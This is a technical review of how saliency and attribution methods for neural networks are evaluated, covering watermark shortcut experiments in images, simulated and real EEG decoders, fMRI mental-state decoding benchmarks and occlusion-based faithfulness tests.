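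Without the watermark, the same area had an RIW of about 1.0 to 1.2 for every method and kind of training. In the confounded data, a missing watermark is as informative as a visible one, because it suggests a cat. A method that highlights informative areas should therefore have highlighted the empty area too, but that area scored barely above average.

The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the training data had been confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 percent. Results were similar when the team put the watermark in a different place in each picture.

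The second figure understates the effect of training. The calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, so the huge difference between those two groups counts as unexplained variance when training is the only factor. The published means and standard errors imply that, among watermarked pictures alone, confounded versus balanced training explains roughly 11 percent of the variance for Integrated Gradients and 19 percent for LRP-αβ. That is still not much help to someone with a single network, because an RIW of 1.8 could easily come from a network that relies on a shortcut or from one that has learned to discount it.

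### Brightness and the meaning of zero

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggests a black image as the baseline. If black is encoded as 0 and $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient along the path, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = x_i\, \bar g_i$$

so for a given average gradient, a brighter pixel gets a larger score. A black pixel always gets zero. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, this means that the pixels of a black camera cannot receive any attribution, even if the network recognises the camera by them.

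The watermark brightens the pixels under it. Clark and colleagues blended it in using the rule $x' = 1 - w(1 - x)$, where $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 inside the logo. With $w = 0.2$, a mid-grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises its score by 80 percent if the average gradient stays the same. If the software instead stores the same picture with 0 for white and 1 for black, the watermark takes the pixel from 0.5 to 0.1, and its score falls by 80 percent. The picture looks the same either way, but reversing the scale in effect moves the baseline from black to white.

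The team tested this by training new networks on pictures with the inverted encoding. The networks were as accurate as before, and the confounded ones still depended on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced data. But under all three kinds of training, the watermark now *lowered* the importance of its area in the Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε maps. Integrated Gradients showed the same effect for the confounded and balanced networks and no visible shift for the third group. This is the most damaging result in the paper, since a researcher who used one of these methods could find the shortcut or miss it depending on how a file stores grey.

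With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the RIW after the inversion, as it did with the Laplace filter, so these two methods seem to respond more to edges. "Salience" therefore covers two effects, because the other three methods depend mainly on how far a pixel's value is from zero, which need not match what stands out to a human eye.

Brightness also cannot fully explain the RIW of Integrated Gradients. If the average gradient had the same size at every pixel, that RIW would be 1.4, the same as for the picture itself. The measured values were 1.7 to 2.4, so the difference must come from the networks' gradients.

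Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, isolated the effect of the encoding without retraining. They took a network for handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a copy for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit. Their gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet maps were identical, but their maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros differed. The Integrated Gradients maps matched when the baseline was the darkest value in each dataset. But when they added a checkerboard to every image and again compensated in the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the maps even with that baseline.

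A second study by Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. It used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version reached an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Darkness was as informative as brightness, so a map that followed information should have raised the importance of the lightness channel for both. Four of the five methods raised it for bright pictures and lowered it for dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, raised it for both in the confounded networks and showed no visible difference in the other networks.

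### Could the maps be faithful after all?

Attribution maps gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. These networks also lost accuracy when watermarks appeared, from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test set, so the watermark must have changed their outputs, and a faithful map should show that. The watermark seems to have pushed the output towards "cat" on average, though the networks varied considerably. Half of the pictures in both the balanced and the confounded test sets have a watermark, so if it merely obscured the picture, accuracy should fall about equally in both. It fell further in the confounded set, where most of the watermarks were on dogs.

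For these networks, high importance may therefore be correct as a claim about the model but would be wrong about the training data, which contained no watermarks.

The balanced networks are a better test because the watermark did not affect their accuracy, yet its RIW was still 1.7. Salience could explain this, but so could the way the team measured importance. To recover the fur under a watermark, a network may have to add some watermarked pixels and subtract others. If two pixels have scores of +0.3 and −0.3, their net effect is zero, but their absolute values sum to 0.6. Dropping the sign therefore hides the difference between a watermark that pushes the output towards "dog" and one whose contributions cancel. A direct check would compare the sum of the watermark's signed scores with the change in the network's output when the watermark is added.

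Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closer to such a check. They added a hospital tag to X-rays of hands and knees and trained some networks to rely on it. They also trained control networks and confirmed that adding the tag changed these networks' predictions to the associated class in fewer than 10 percent of cases. They then used the structural similarity index to compare each network's maps with an ideal map that contained only the tag.

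| Method | Hands, relies on tag | Hands, control | Knees, relies on tag | Knees, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The tag also appears in the control networks' maps, and for the knee X-rays the SmoothGrad maps hardly differ between the two kinds of network. A control network's output could still have shifted without changing the predicted class, so the objection about faithfulness still applies in a weaker form. The team also tested a shortcut that is hard to see, a blurred background, and no method reliably revealed that a network depended on it. A reader who relies on visible highlights may therefore suspect a prominent object that the network doesn't depend on, or miss a less visible shortcut that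 it does.

Other experiments show that the network also affects attribution. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave photographs of birds random labels and marked one class with an artefact such as a watermark, a blur or a change of brightness, so any network with high accuracy had to be using the artefact. For watermarks, the share of importance that SHAP gave to the marked area rose steadily as the network's accuracy improved during training. The watermark stayed the same, so its salience cannot explain the rise. Most other combinations of method and artefact showed only a weak or noisy trend, and no method consistently assigned nearly all the importance to the artefact. Making the artefact more visible consistently raised its share only for SHAP with watermarks, which is evidence against salience as a general explanation.

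The horse study contains a similar counterexample. In the same photograph, the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the tag and the deep network's map left it blank, and removing the tag did not change the deep network's output. The comparison is imperfect because the team used a different LRP rule for each classifier. The deep network's rule was LRP-αβ, which separated confounded from balanced training best in the cat and dog experiment. Clark and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so they did not show that a Fisher vector classifier's map would highlight a tag the classifier does not use.

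Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a shortcut with almost no contrast. They grouped the deep network's maps by similarity and noticed an odd cluster among those for aeroplanes. The network was using the padding at the edges of the pictures, which for aeroplanes is mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, yet inspecting maps one by one had not revealed the shortcut.

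### Edge filters on simple shapes

An earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), had already raised the suspicion that attribution methods do little more than detect edges. *XAI-TRIS* introduced the images of block shapes on which Gjølbye and colleagues later tested PatternLocal. It applied 16 attribution methods to three kinds of network and compared the results with edge filters, random maps and the raw image. When neighbouring background pixels shared noise, the Laplace filter, one of the edge filters, beat nearly all the methods on the moving shapes and the combinations of two shapes.

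In this benchmark, the shapes have sharp edges and the correlated background is smooth, so the salient pixels are largely the informative ones. A method that merely copied edges should have done about as well as the filter, but most methods did worse. The benchmark therefore shows that the methods recovered the signal poorly, but it cannot separate salience from information as the watermark experiment does. It also shows how a method could score well merely by following contrast on any test where the planted signal is brighter or sharper than its surroundings.

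Clark and colleagues suspect that the same coincidence explains some apparent successes in medicine, because many brain lesions stand out in MRI, as do many cancer cells under the microscope. They did not test medical images, where the effect may take a different form. Researchers often standardise scans so that the average intensity is zero. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients would then be biased towards unusually dark tissue as much as unusually bright tissue, and tissue of average brightness would get a score near zero even if the network depended on it.

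## Simulated EEG with a known signal

Clark and colleagues knew which pixels their watermark covered because they had put it there. People who record EEG have no such answer key. The activity they are looking for is much weaker than the background, and it varies in strength and timing from one repetition of a task to the next. It also spreads, because current from one patch of cortex flows through the brain, skull and scalp and reaches every electrode. This is called volume conduction. If source $k$ has activity $s_k(t)$, the electrodes record

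$$x(t) = \sum_k a_k\, s_k(t) + e(t)$$

where the vector $a_k$ gives the strength with which the source reaches each electrode, and $e(t)$ is sensor noise. The sources overlap at every electrode, so nobody can look at $x(t)$ and mark the signal by hand.

When the correct map is unknown, researchers have sometimes graded one attribution method against another. In *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022) proposed a correction to Integrated Gradients and tested it by treating the results of Shapley sampling, which approximates Shapley values, as the true contributions. But the correction itself uses Shapley sampling on a few examples to adjust the scores, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

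In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated the recordings so that they would know the correct answers. They had searched the literature in late 2021 and found 33 EEG studies that explained a deep network, most often with the plain gradient.

### Three tasks with planted signals

The simulation used a detailed model of a human head. For each one-second recording, the team placed a signal at a chosen spot in the brain, added noise from dozens of random spots, and calculated what 62 electrodes would pick up. They also added independent noise at each electrode.

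In the temporal task, a network had to recognise four kinds of brief deflection: a positive peak at 60 milliseconds, a positive peak at 900, and a negative peak at 500 from either of two groups of sources. In the spectral task, every recording contained a burst of oscillation lasting about half a second, and the network had to name its frequency band. In the spatial task, it had to tell whether the source lay in the left or right hemisphere.

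The team trained a separate convolutional network for each task at five noise levels. The signal had a little under half the power of the noise at the mildest level, −3.5 decibels, and about one two-hundredth at −23 decibels.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Temporal | Spectral | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 dB | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| −12 dB | 95.4% | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| −16 dB | 90.2% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
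| −19 dB | 84.9% | 57.1% | 82.1% |
| −23 dB | 73.7% | 42.0% | 71.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

They then computed maps with twelve methods. Eight were the gradient, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The other four were Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, LayerCAM and FullGrad. Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps using higher derivatives, while ScoreCAM weights each feature map by the network's output when that map masks the input. LayerCAM draws on several layers, and FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's bias terms.

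For the temporal and spectral tasks, they scored each map by relevance mass accuracy. With $M$ for the set of time points and electrodes that contain the planted signal,

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} \phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}$$

Volume conduction puts every electrode in $M$, so this measure only tests whether a map highlights the right moment. That test is demanding in the temporal task, where a map spread evenly over the second would score only about 0.05 to 0.1. In the spectral task, an even map would score about 0.5, just under the 0.55 that the team counted as accurate. The measure also ignores frequency, so a good score on the spectral task shows that a method found the burst but doesn't show whether it found the frequency band that distinguished the classes.

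For the spatial task, they measured the cosine similarity between the map and the signal's true distribution over the scalp. They also repeated the weight and label randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues for every task and noise level.

### Accurate maps that hardly depend on training

DeepLIFT located the brief deflections best, closely followed by LRP and gradient times input. Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM were worst, because they start from a late layer with poor time resolution. The network halves its time resolution four times before that layer, so neighbouring positions there are 64 milliseconds apart, more than the width of the shortest deflection. The ranking was similar for the bursts, though most methods scored well on them.

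The methods ranked differently on the spatial task, where Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM came closest to the true scalp distribution, followed by Grad-CAM++, FullGrad and LayerCAM. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input scored somewhat lower, and guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM did worst. But ScoreCAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad were also among the methods whose maps changed least when the labels or the weights were randomized. A map can therefore be accurate about the data without depending on what the model learned.

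If two maps both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a third, their similarity to each other is at least 0.62. So when a trained network's map closely matches both the truth and an untrained network's map, the untrained network's map must also be fairly close to the truth. This doesn't require much detail, because broad, smooth maps can score high on cosine similarity. Suppose a source reaches four electrodes with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. A map that gives all four the same score has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the truth, while a map that marks only the strongest electrode has 0.73.

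The simulation probably helped as well. Electrodes near the planted source record larger swings, and even random filters pass these on. Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM and FullGrad, in their usual forms, combine a network's internal signals with mostly positive weights, so the pattern of strong activity remains regardless of what the network has learned. Ordinary Grad-CAM allows negative weights, which may be why its maps did change after randomization. In the simulated recordings, the only source that stood out also determined the label. In real EEG, the most prominent activity is often the alpha rhythm at the back of the head, which may be unrelated to the label. In that case, a map that followed strong activity would be wrong.

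The plain gradient located the signal well in all three tasks, but its maps were not specific to the class or the model. This is a problem for the field, which used the gradient more than any other method. It also differs from what Adebayo and colleagues found for photographs, where the gradient passed both tests. Some of the difference may come from signs. The library that supplied several of the methods returns absolute gradients by default but keeps the signs for DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input. If Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used that default, the gradient faced a harder test, because signed maps lose their correlation much more easily when the weights change. Their formula for the gradient has no absolute value, so it is unclear whether they did.

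They recommend DeepLIFT or LRP in general, and Grad-CAM for the scalp distribution when the decoder is accurate. Grad-CAM's spatial accuracy fell faster than that of other methods in heavy noise. The good results of LRP and gradient times input should count roughly as one result, because the two methods are nearly identical in this kind of network.

### What the simulation left out

Each simulated recording had one planted source and no artifacts from blinks, muscle activity or heartbeat. Decoders for real EEG often have to handle these artifacts, and their predictions sometimes rely on them.

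The simulation is also a weak test for suppressor variables. Noise from one spot in the brain reaches many electrodes, so a network could use a distant electrode to cancel noise near the source. But in the temporal and spectral tasks every electrode counts as correct, so the test would not penalize a map that highlighted this distant electrode at the right moment. For example, basic LRP and gradient times input give a large score to the heartbeat channel of the two-channel decoder from Haufe and colleagues. The methods that did best in the simulation can still mislead a reader about which electrodes carry information.

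The team tested one convolutional architecture and said other kinds of network would need their own analysis. Since then, many EEG researchers have moved to foundation models, which learn from large collections of unlabelled recordings before further training on a particular task. Most are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of a recording.

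### Maps of EEG foundation models

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite the simulation as evidence that LRP and gradient times input pass randomization tests on EEG. They applied both methods to foundation models, using a version of LRP with extra rules for attention. In one model, NeuroRVQ, LRP's relevance scores grew about a hundredfold at each of twelve blocks and lost their spatial structure, so they used gradient times input, which gave clearer maps. They checked that the two methods agreed on other networks, but this is only mild reassurance because the methods are closely related.

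Their maps mostly highlighted the expected areas, such as central electrodes for movement. Širca and colleagues call this necessary but not sufficient. In their own results for imagined hand movement, the maps of three networks also highlighted frontal electrodes, which suggests eye movements.

Širca and colleagues also silenced whole regions of electrodes. In one dataset of real movements, silencing the central region lowered the networks' accuracy by 23.5 to 32.3 percentage points, while silencing a control region lowered it by at most 9.7. But in a dataset of imagined movements from the PhysioNet archive, all six networks lost more accuracy when the control region was silenced than when the central region was. The researchers blamed eye movements and left the PhysioNet movement data out of their attribution analysis.

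Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, did compute maps for recordings from the same PhysioNet collection. They trained the foundation model LaBraM five times to tell left-hand from right-hand movements, real or imagined. Three of the networks did little better than chance on new people, and maps of such networks highlighted electrodes near the eyes. The targets appeared on the left or right of a screen, so people probably looked towards them. The other two were over 70 percent accurate, but even their maps peaked closer to brain areas linked with eye movements than to the hand area. The region test of Širca and colleagues, which doesn't use attribution, points to the same problem, so this is one of the better cases for using attribution maps to find shortcuts.

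The same team also tested the method on real EEG where the correct answer was partly known. They trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats, whose electrical field is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. The maps peaked at Iz, at the base of the skull, the closest electrode in their setup. This shows that the method can find a real signal in a transformer, though a map that only followed the strength of the heartbeat would peak there too. The sign of the scores flipped between training runs, so the maps were consistent about where the evidence was but not about which class it supported. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of LRP rests partly on comparisons using other kinds of network.

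The advice on Grad-CAM drawn from the simulation has transferred less well. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied six attribution methods to five foundation models. They masked each electrode in turn and correlated the drop in the model's output with the electrode's attribution score. For CBraMod on recordings from healthy people, the correlation was 0.98 for Integrated Gradients and −0.34 for Grad-CAM. They explain that positions inside a transformer need not correspond to places on the scalp.

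They measure reliability by masking and by agreement between methods, and they also compare their results with earlier findings on depression. That last comparison is easy to pass. They mark six of the 19 electrodes as clinically relevant to depression, and three of these were among the five that Integrated Gradients ranked highest for CBraMod. About 15 percent of random lists of five electrodes would include at least three of the six.

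### Which checks EEG researchers run

Tests that remove or restore parts of the input are now common. In *Cortical-SSM*, Suzuki, Nagashima and Sugiura (2025) used a variant of Grad-CAM to explain a decoder of imagined hand movements and plotted two curves. The deletion curve shows how fast the output falls as the highest-scoring inputs are removed, and the insertion curve how fast it rises as they are restored. On both curves, the order given by the map did clearly better than a random order. This is evidence that the decoder depends on the highlighted inputs. However, if the network had learned to use the signal, a map that showed where the signal was but did not depend on the network would also pass.

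*Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) removed electrodes, frequencies and time segments from recordings of imagined movements and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell, with confidence intervals across nine people. When the results were averaged over the classes, the only frequencies whose removal had a clear effect were 11 to 13 hertz. Removing them lowered the probability by 1.66 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.44 to 3.14).

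Permutation importance needs no gradients. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the recordings and measures how much accuracy drops. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, used it on decoders of MEG, the magnetic counterpart of EEG, and warns that a feature may contain information even if it doesn't influence the decoder. Volume conduction makes this likely, because a neighbouring electrode can often replace the shuffled one. In one analysis he therefore shuffled groups of four neighbouring channels in windows of 100 milliseconds.

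Randomization tests seem to be rarer, and Širca and colleagues rely on the simulation results. *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms* instead checks whether the electrode ranking stays stable across random seeds, recording sessions and groups of participants. Checking stability is useful, but a map that did not depend on the network would also be very stable.

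The plain gradient is still in use. *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram* (2026) applies it alongside four other methods, including a modified Grad-CAM. The maps explain the output of the convolutional part of the model. A later part uses neighbouring time windows to decide the sleep stage, so the maps can miss the reason for the final decision.

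Some researchers now draw more cautious conclusions from attribution maps. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression, warns against treating them as direct neurophysiological evidence. The methods it compared agreed only partly. DeepSHAP differed from the rest, and it builds on DeepLIFT, the most consistent method in the simulation.

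Agreement with earlier findings is still a common argument for a map. Martelli, Colella and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research*, reviewed eleven studies and call the field preliminary. They also suggest that maps highlighting theta and alpha activity support the neurobiological relevance of the features, because earlier work found both to be atypical in autism. But by their description, that earlier work found more delta, theta, beta and gamma activity in autism, and less alpha. These are all five standard frequency bands, so a map that highlighted any of them would have agreed with the literature.

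## Mental states decoded from fMRI, where faithful maps match brain maps less well

Many EEG studies compare their maps with whatever earlier papers found. Researchers who use fMRI have a better reference, because a standard analysis of the same scans already produces a map of the brain. This analysis is the general linear model, which fits the signal $y_v(t)$ in each voxel $v$ separately:

$$y_v(t) = \sum_k \beta_{vk}\, h_k(t) + \varepsilon_v(t)$$

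Here $\beta_{vk}$ is the weight of condition $k$, and $h_k(t)$ is the condition's timing, smoothed to allow for the slow response of blood flow. To find voxels that respond to faces, the analyst compares the weight for faces with the weights for the other conditions in each person, then tests whether the difference is consistent across people. This gives each voxel a score that does not depend on any other voxel.

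In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) compared attribution maps with brain maps and tested whether the attribution maps were faithful to the decoder. The maps from more faithful methods matched the brain maps less well.

### Three experiments, ten networks each

In the first experiment, people either felt painful heat on the forearm or looked at a photo of an ex-partner and thought about the break-up. In the second, they moved their left or right fingers, left or right toes, or tongue. In the third, they looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools. The decoder, a small 3D convolutional network, predicted the state from one map of brain responses per trial. The team trained ten networks for each experiment, each with a different random seed, and tested them on the held-out fifth of the participants.

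The first version, posted in 2022, was titled *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*. The published version uses the same number of people but a new selection of test participants and new network designs.

| | Heat or rejection | Movements | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58 | 44 | 44 |
| States | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Test accuracy, 2022 preprint | 89.0% | 95.6% | 84.5% |
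| Test accuracy, published version | 89.3% | 96.2% | 77.8% |

Only the picture decoder changed much. Its network shrank from four layers with 16 filters each to three layers with four filters each, and the test group had only about nine people, so either could explain the drop. The conflict between the two tests appears in both versions.

### Two scores that pull apart

To compare an attribution map with a brain map, the team used mutual information, which measures how much a voxel's value in one map reveals about its value in the other:

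$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is zero if the two values are independent. Unlike correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. A network may recognise faces partly by voxels that are *less* active than usual, and its map may give these voxels high positive scores where the brain map has negative ones. Mutual information counts this as agreement. Ordinary correlation gave the same pattern of results, so the choice of measure matters little here. The published version adds a second reference map, predicted from the neuroimaging literature.

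To measure faithfulness, the team set the highest-scoring voxels to zero, in steps up to half of the brain, and recorded when accuracy first fell to chance. They considered a method more faithful if this happened earlier.

The table gives the published verdicts. The second column is an addition, and "input" there includes the difference between the input and a baseline.

| Method | Multiplies by the input | Matches the brain map | Faithful | Changes with weights and labels |
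|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient times input | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | Yes |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, here 50 random trials. No method both matched the brain map and was faithful.

The maps for faces illustrate the mismatch. Nearly all the methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces. The general linear model also found activity in the superior temporal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the precuneus. The gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation maps included these areas, but the DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP maps did not.

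### Why a faithful map can omit the signal

Thomas and colleagues attribute the conflict to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels behave alike, so a network needs only some of them. Suppose voxels 1, 2 and 3 record the same signal $s$, voxels 4, 5 and 6 record only noise, and the trained network is $f(x) = x_1$. The general linear model tests each voxel separately and finds the signal in the first three, so the brain map is $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$. A perfectly faithful map is $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. It omits voxels 2 and 3, even though they carry the same signal as voxel 1, because changing them does not affect the output.

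The faithful map then scores better on the occlusion test, because removing its top voxel alone disables the network. Removing voxels in the order of the brain map, breaking ties at random, would disable it after two voxels on average.

A second network, $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$, gives the same output as the first for every real scan. Its faithful map spreads the score equally over the three voxels and matches the brain map perfectly. Whether a faithful map matches the brain map therefore depends on how training happened to divide the weight among redundant voxels.

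Redundancy explains why faithful maps have gaps, but it doesn't fully explain why gradient maps have fewer. The gradient of $f(x) = x_1$ is also $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, and both the gradient and Integrated Gradients give zero to any voxel the network doesn't use. Thomas and colleagues argue that the gradient covers more voxels because it marks every voxel the decision is sensitive to, whether or not that voxel contributed in the current trial. This is plausible for voxels that the network uses a little or that are inactive in a given trial.

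The way the team removed voxels must also play a part. Take a decoder with the output

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$$

that reports a face when the output is positive, and a trial with $x = (0.1,\ 3,\ 1)$. The output is $0.3 + 3 - 2 = 1.3$, so the decoder correctly reports a face.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Output after removing the top voxel | After removing the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
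| Gradient, absolute value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 3 | −2 | −1.7 | −2.0 |

Setting voxels to zero in the order of the gradient makes the decoder *more* certain of the face, because voxel 1 was already almost zero and voxel 3 was evidence against a face. Gradient times input ranks the voxel that matters first. But changing each voxel by 0.1 instead would have made voxel 1 have the largest effect, as the gradient predicts. In the benchmark, the faithfulness test sets voxels to zero, and the methods that passed are exactly those that multiply by the input or its distance from a baseline. The team also used absolute values for the gradient and SmoothGrad, which put them at a further disadvantage. The result is therefore good evidence about the effect of setting voxels to zero, but weaker evidence that the gradient misdescribes the network.

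### Networks that memorized shuffled labels

The team also ran the two randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues. For the label test, they trained networks on shuffled mental-state labels for 1,000 passes through the data. In the three experiments, these networks correctly predicted 94.9, 76.0 and 84.0 percent of the shuffled training labels, but only 55.3, 22.5 and 17.5 percent of the labels in validation data, which is close to guessing. The networks had memorized their training trials without learning anything general about pain, movement or pictures.

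Maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT SHAP changed most when the labels or weights were random. This is nearly the reverse of the simulated EEG results, where the gradient's maps were not specific to the model and researchers judged that LRP and gradient times input passed. It also differs from the results for photographs, where guided backpropagation failed.

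Mutual information may explain the first reversal. Like a correlation of absolute scores, it stays above zero for two unrelated maps that were both multiplied by the same scan. DeepLIFT SHAP doesn't fully fit this explanation, because it also multiplies by the difference between the scan and a baseline. Guided backpropagation may have done better than on photographs because the networks had only four or eight filters per layer, while the proof by Nie and colleagues that it reconstructs the input relies on averaging over many filters.

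The results don't support all of the paper's advice. Its introduction recommends DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients partly because they did well in these tests, but its summary of the results lists both as insensitive to the model and the labels. The statistical comparison used DeepLIFT as the reference, so DeepLIFT's poor mark means only that other methods did better. Among the faithful methods, the case for DeepLIFT SHAP is strongest.

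### One family for the model and another for the brain

Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT SHAP, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients for learning how a decoder reaches its decisions. They recommend guided backpropagation or the gradient for learning how mental states relate to brain activity, because their maps agree best with other evidence.

If the best map of the brain is the one closest to the general linear model's, it is unclear why one would train a network, since the general linear model is faster and comes with a significance test. The networks were also given single-trial responses estimated by a general linear model, so the brain map summarizes much the same numbers. The main reason to prefer a network is that it can find patterns across voxels that no single voxel reveals. The general linear model cannot detect these patterns, so a map that correctly showed them would score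 lower for doing so.

Trusting guided backpropagation on a mental state that nobody has mapped would require evidence that it finds something real that the general linear model misses. Agreement between the two methods on familiar tasks, such as recovering the face area where everyone expects it, could be defended as a calibration, but it cannot provide that evidence. The advice from Thomas and colleagues is partly in line with this objection. They recommend comparing every attribution map with a standard analysis, and they think simpler decoders could handle many studies with a few states and up to a hundred people.

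McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks and Adversarial Robustness*, raise other problems with using brain maps as a standard. A map of activations doesn't show where extra activity would count against a state. It also describes a population, whereas a network's gradient differs from person to person. Using it as a standard also assumes that it contains all the information there is. They compared each participant's attribution map with the difference between the activity typical of the correct task and the average over all tasks. In scans from the Human Connectome Project, which also supplied the movement and picture experiments above, several kinds of decoder were close to the highest possible accuracy, but the quality of their maps varied widely. Training the networks to resist small changes to the input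 improved the maps without lowering accuracy. The new standard accounts better for negative evidence and individual differences, but it is still a difference of averages at each voxel, so it also misses information carried only by combinations of voxels.

Agreement with a reference can also rise without any clear change in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify brain tumours in MRI. They added a penalty that encouraged a scan's Grad-CAM map to stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The share of the map inside the tumour rose from 11 to 18 percent. Compared with the old networks, the new ones did better on one removal test, worse on another and no differently on a third. These differences were no larger than the variation between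 groups of patients, so the tests provide no evidence that the new maps describe their networks better.

### What occlusion does to a decoder

Scans with zeroed voxels are unnatural inputs, and in the mental-state benchmark accuracy sometimes fell below chance, which missing information alone cannot cause. Thomas and colleagues explain that an occluded pattern may consistently resemble a different state. This also complicates their measure, because they take a fall to chance as a sign that all the information the network relied on is gone. If a two-state decoder's accuracy falls past 50 percent to 30 as more voxels are zeroed, the decoder is still using information from the scan, but incorrectly.

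The benchmark removed individual voxels by rank, although the same three researchers had earlier recommended testing whole regions. Results also depend on the size of the removed patches and the value that fills them. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) tested different colours for covering segments of photographs. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using the same colour for every segment. The difference was greater for smaller segments, which are nearly uniform already. The way the curve is summarized can also change which method ranks highest. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), which filled removed pixels from their surroundings, Integrated Gradients caused by far the fastest initial fall in the curve but then stalled. A score based on the first few steps would favour it more than a score based on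 the whole curve.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the fill on medical scans. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, then removed patches in order of importance. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better.

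They filled the patches with black or white values far outside the range of the scans, or with the darkest value in each scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer skip a patch altogether. Here are the deletion scores for a random order and for three attribution methods that use gradients:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
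| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Every method looks about as good as chance with black fill, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse, but all three are clearly better than a random order with attention masking. A network whose output no longer depended on the scan would average one third over the three classes. Scores of about 0.35 therefore suggest that the first black patches ruined the prediction wherever they were placed.

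Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. Their evidence is weak for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because the confidence intervals of the two overlap in every column. The comparison with a random order is more convincing. The network was also right about only 57 percent of the test scans, though this matters less for a test of faithfulness than it would for a claim about cancer.

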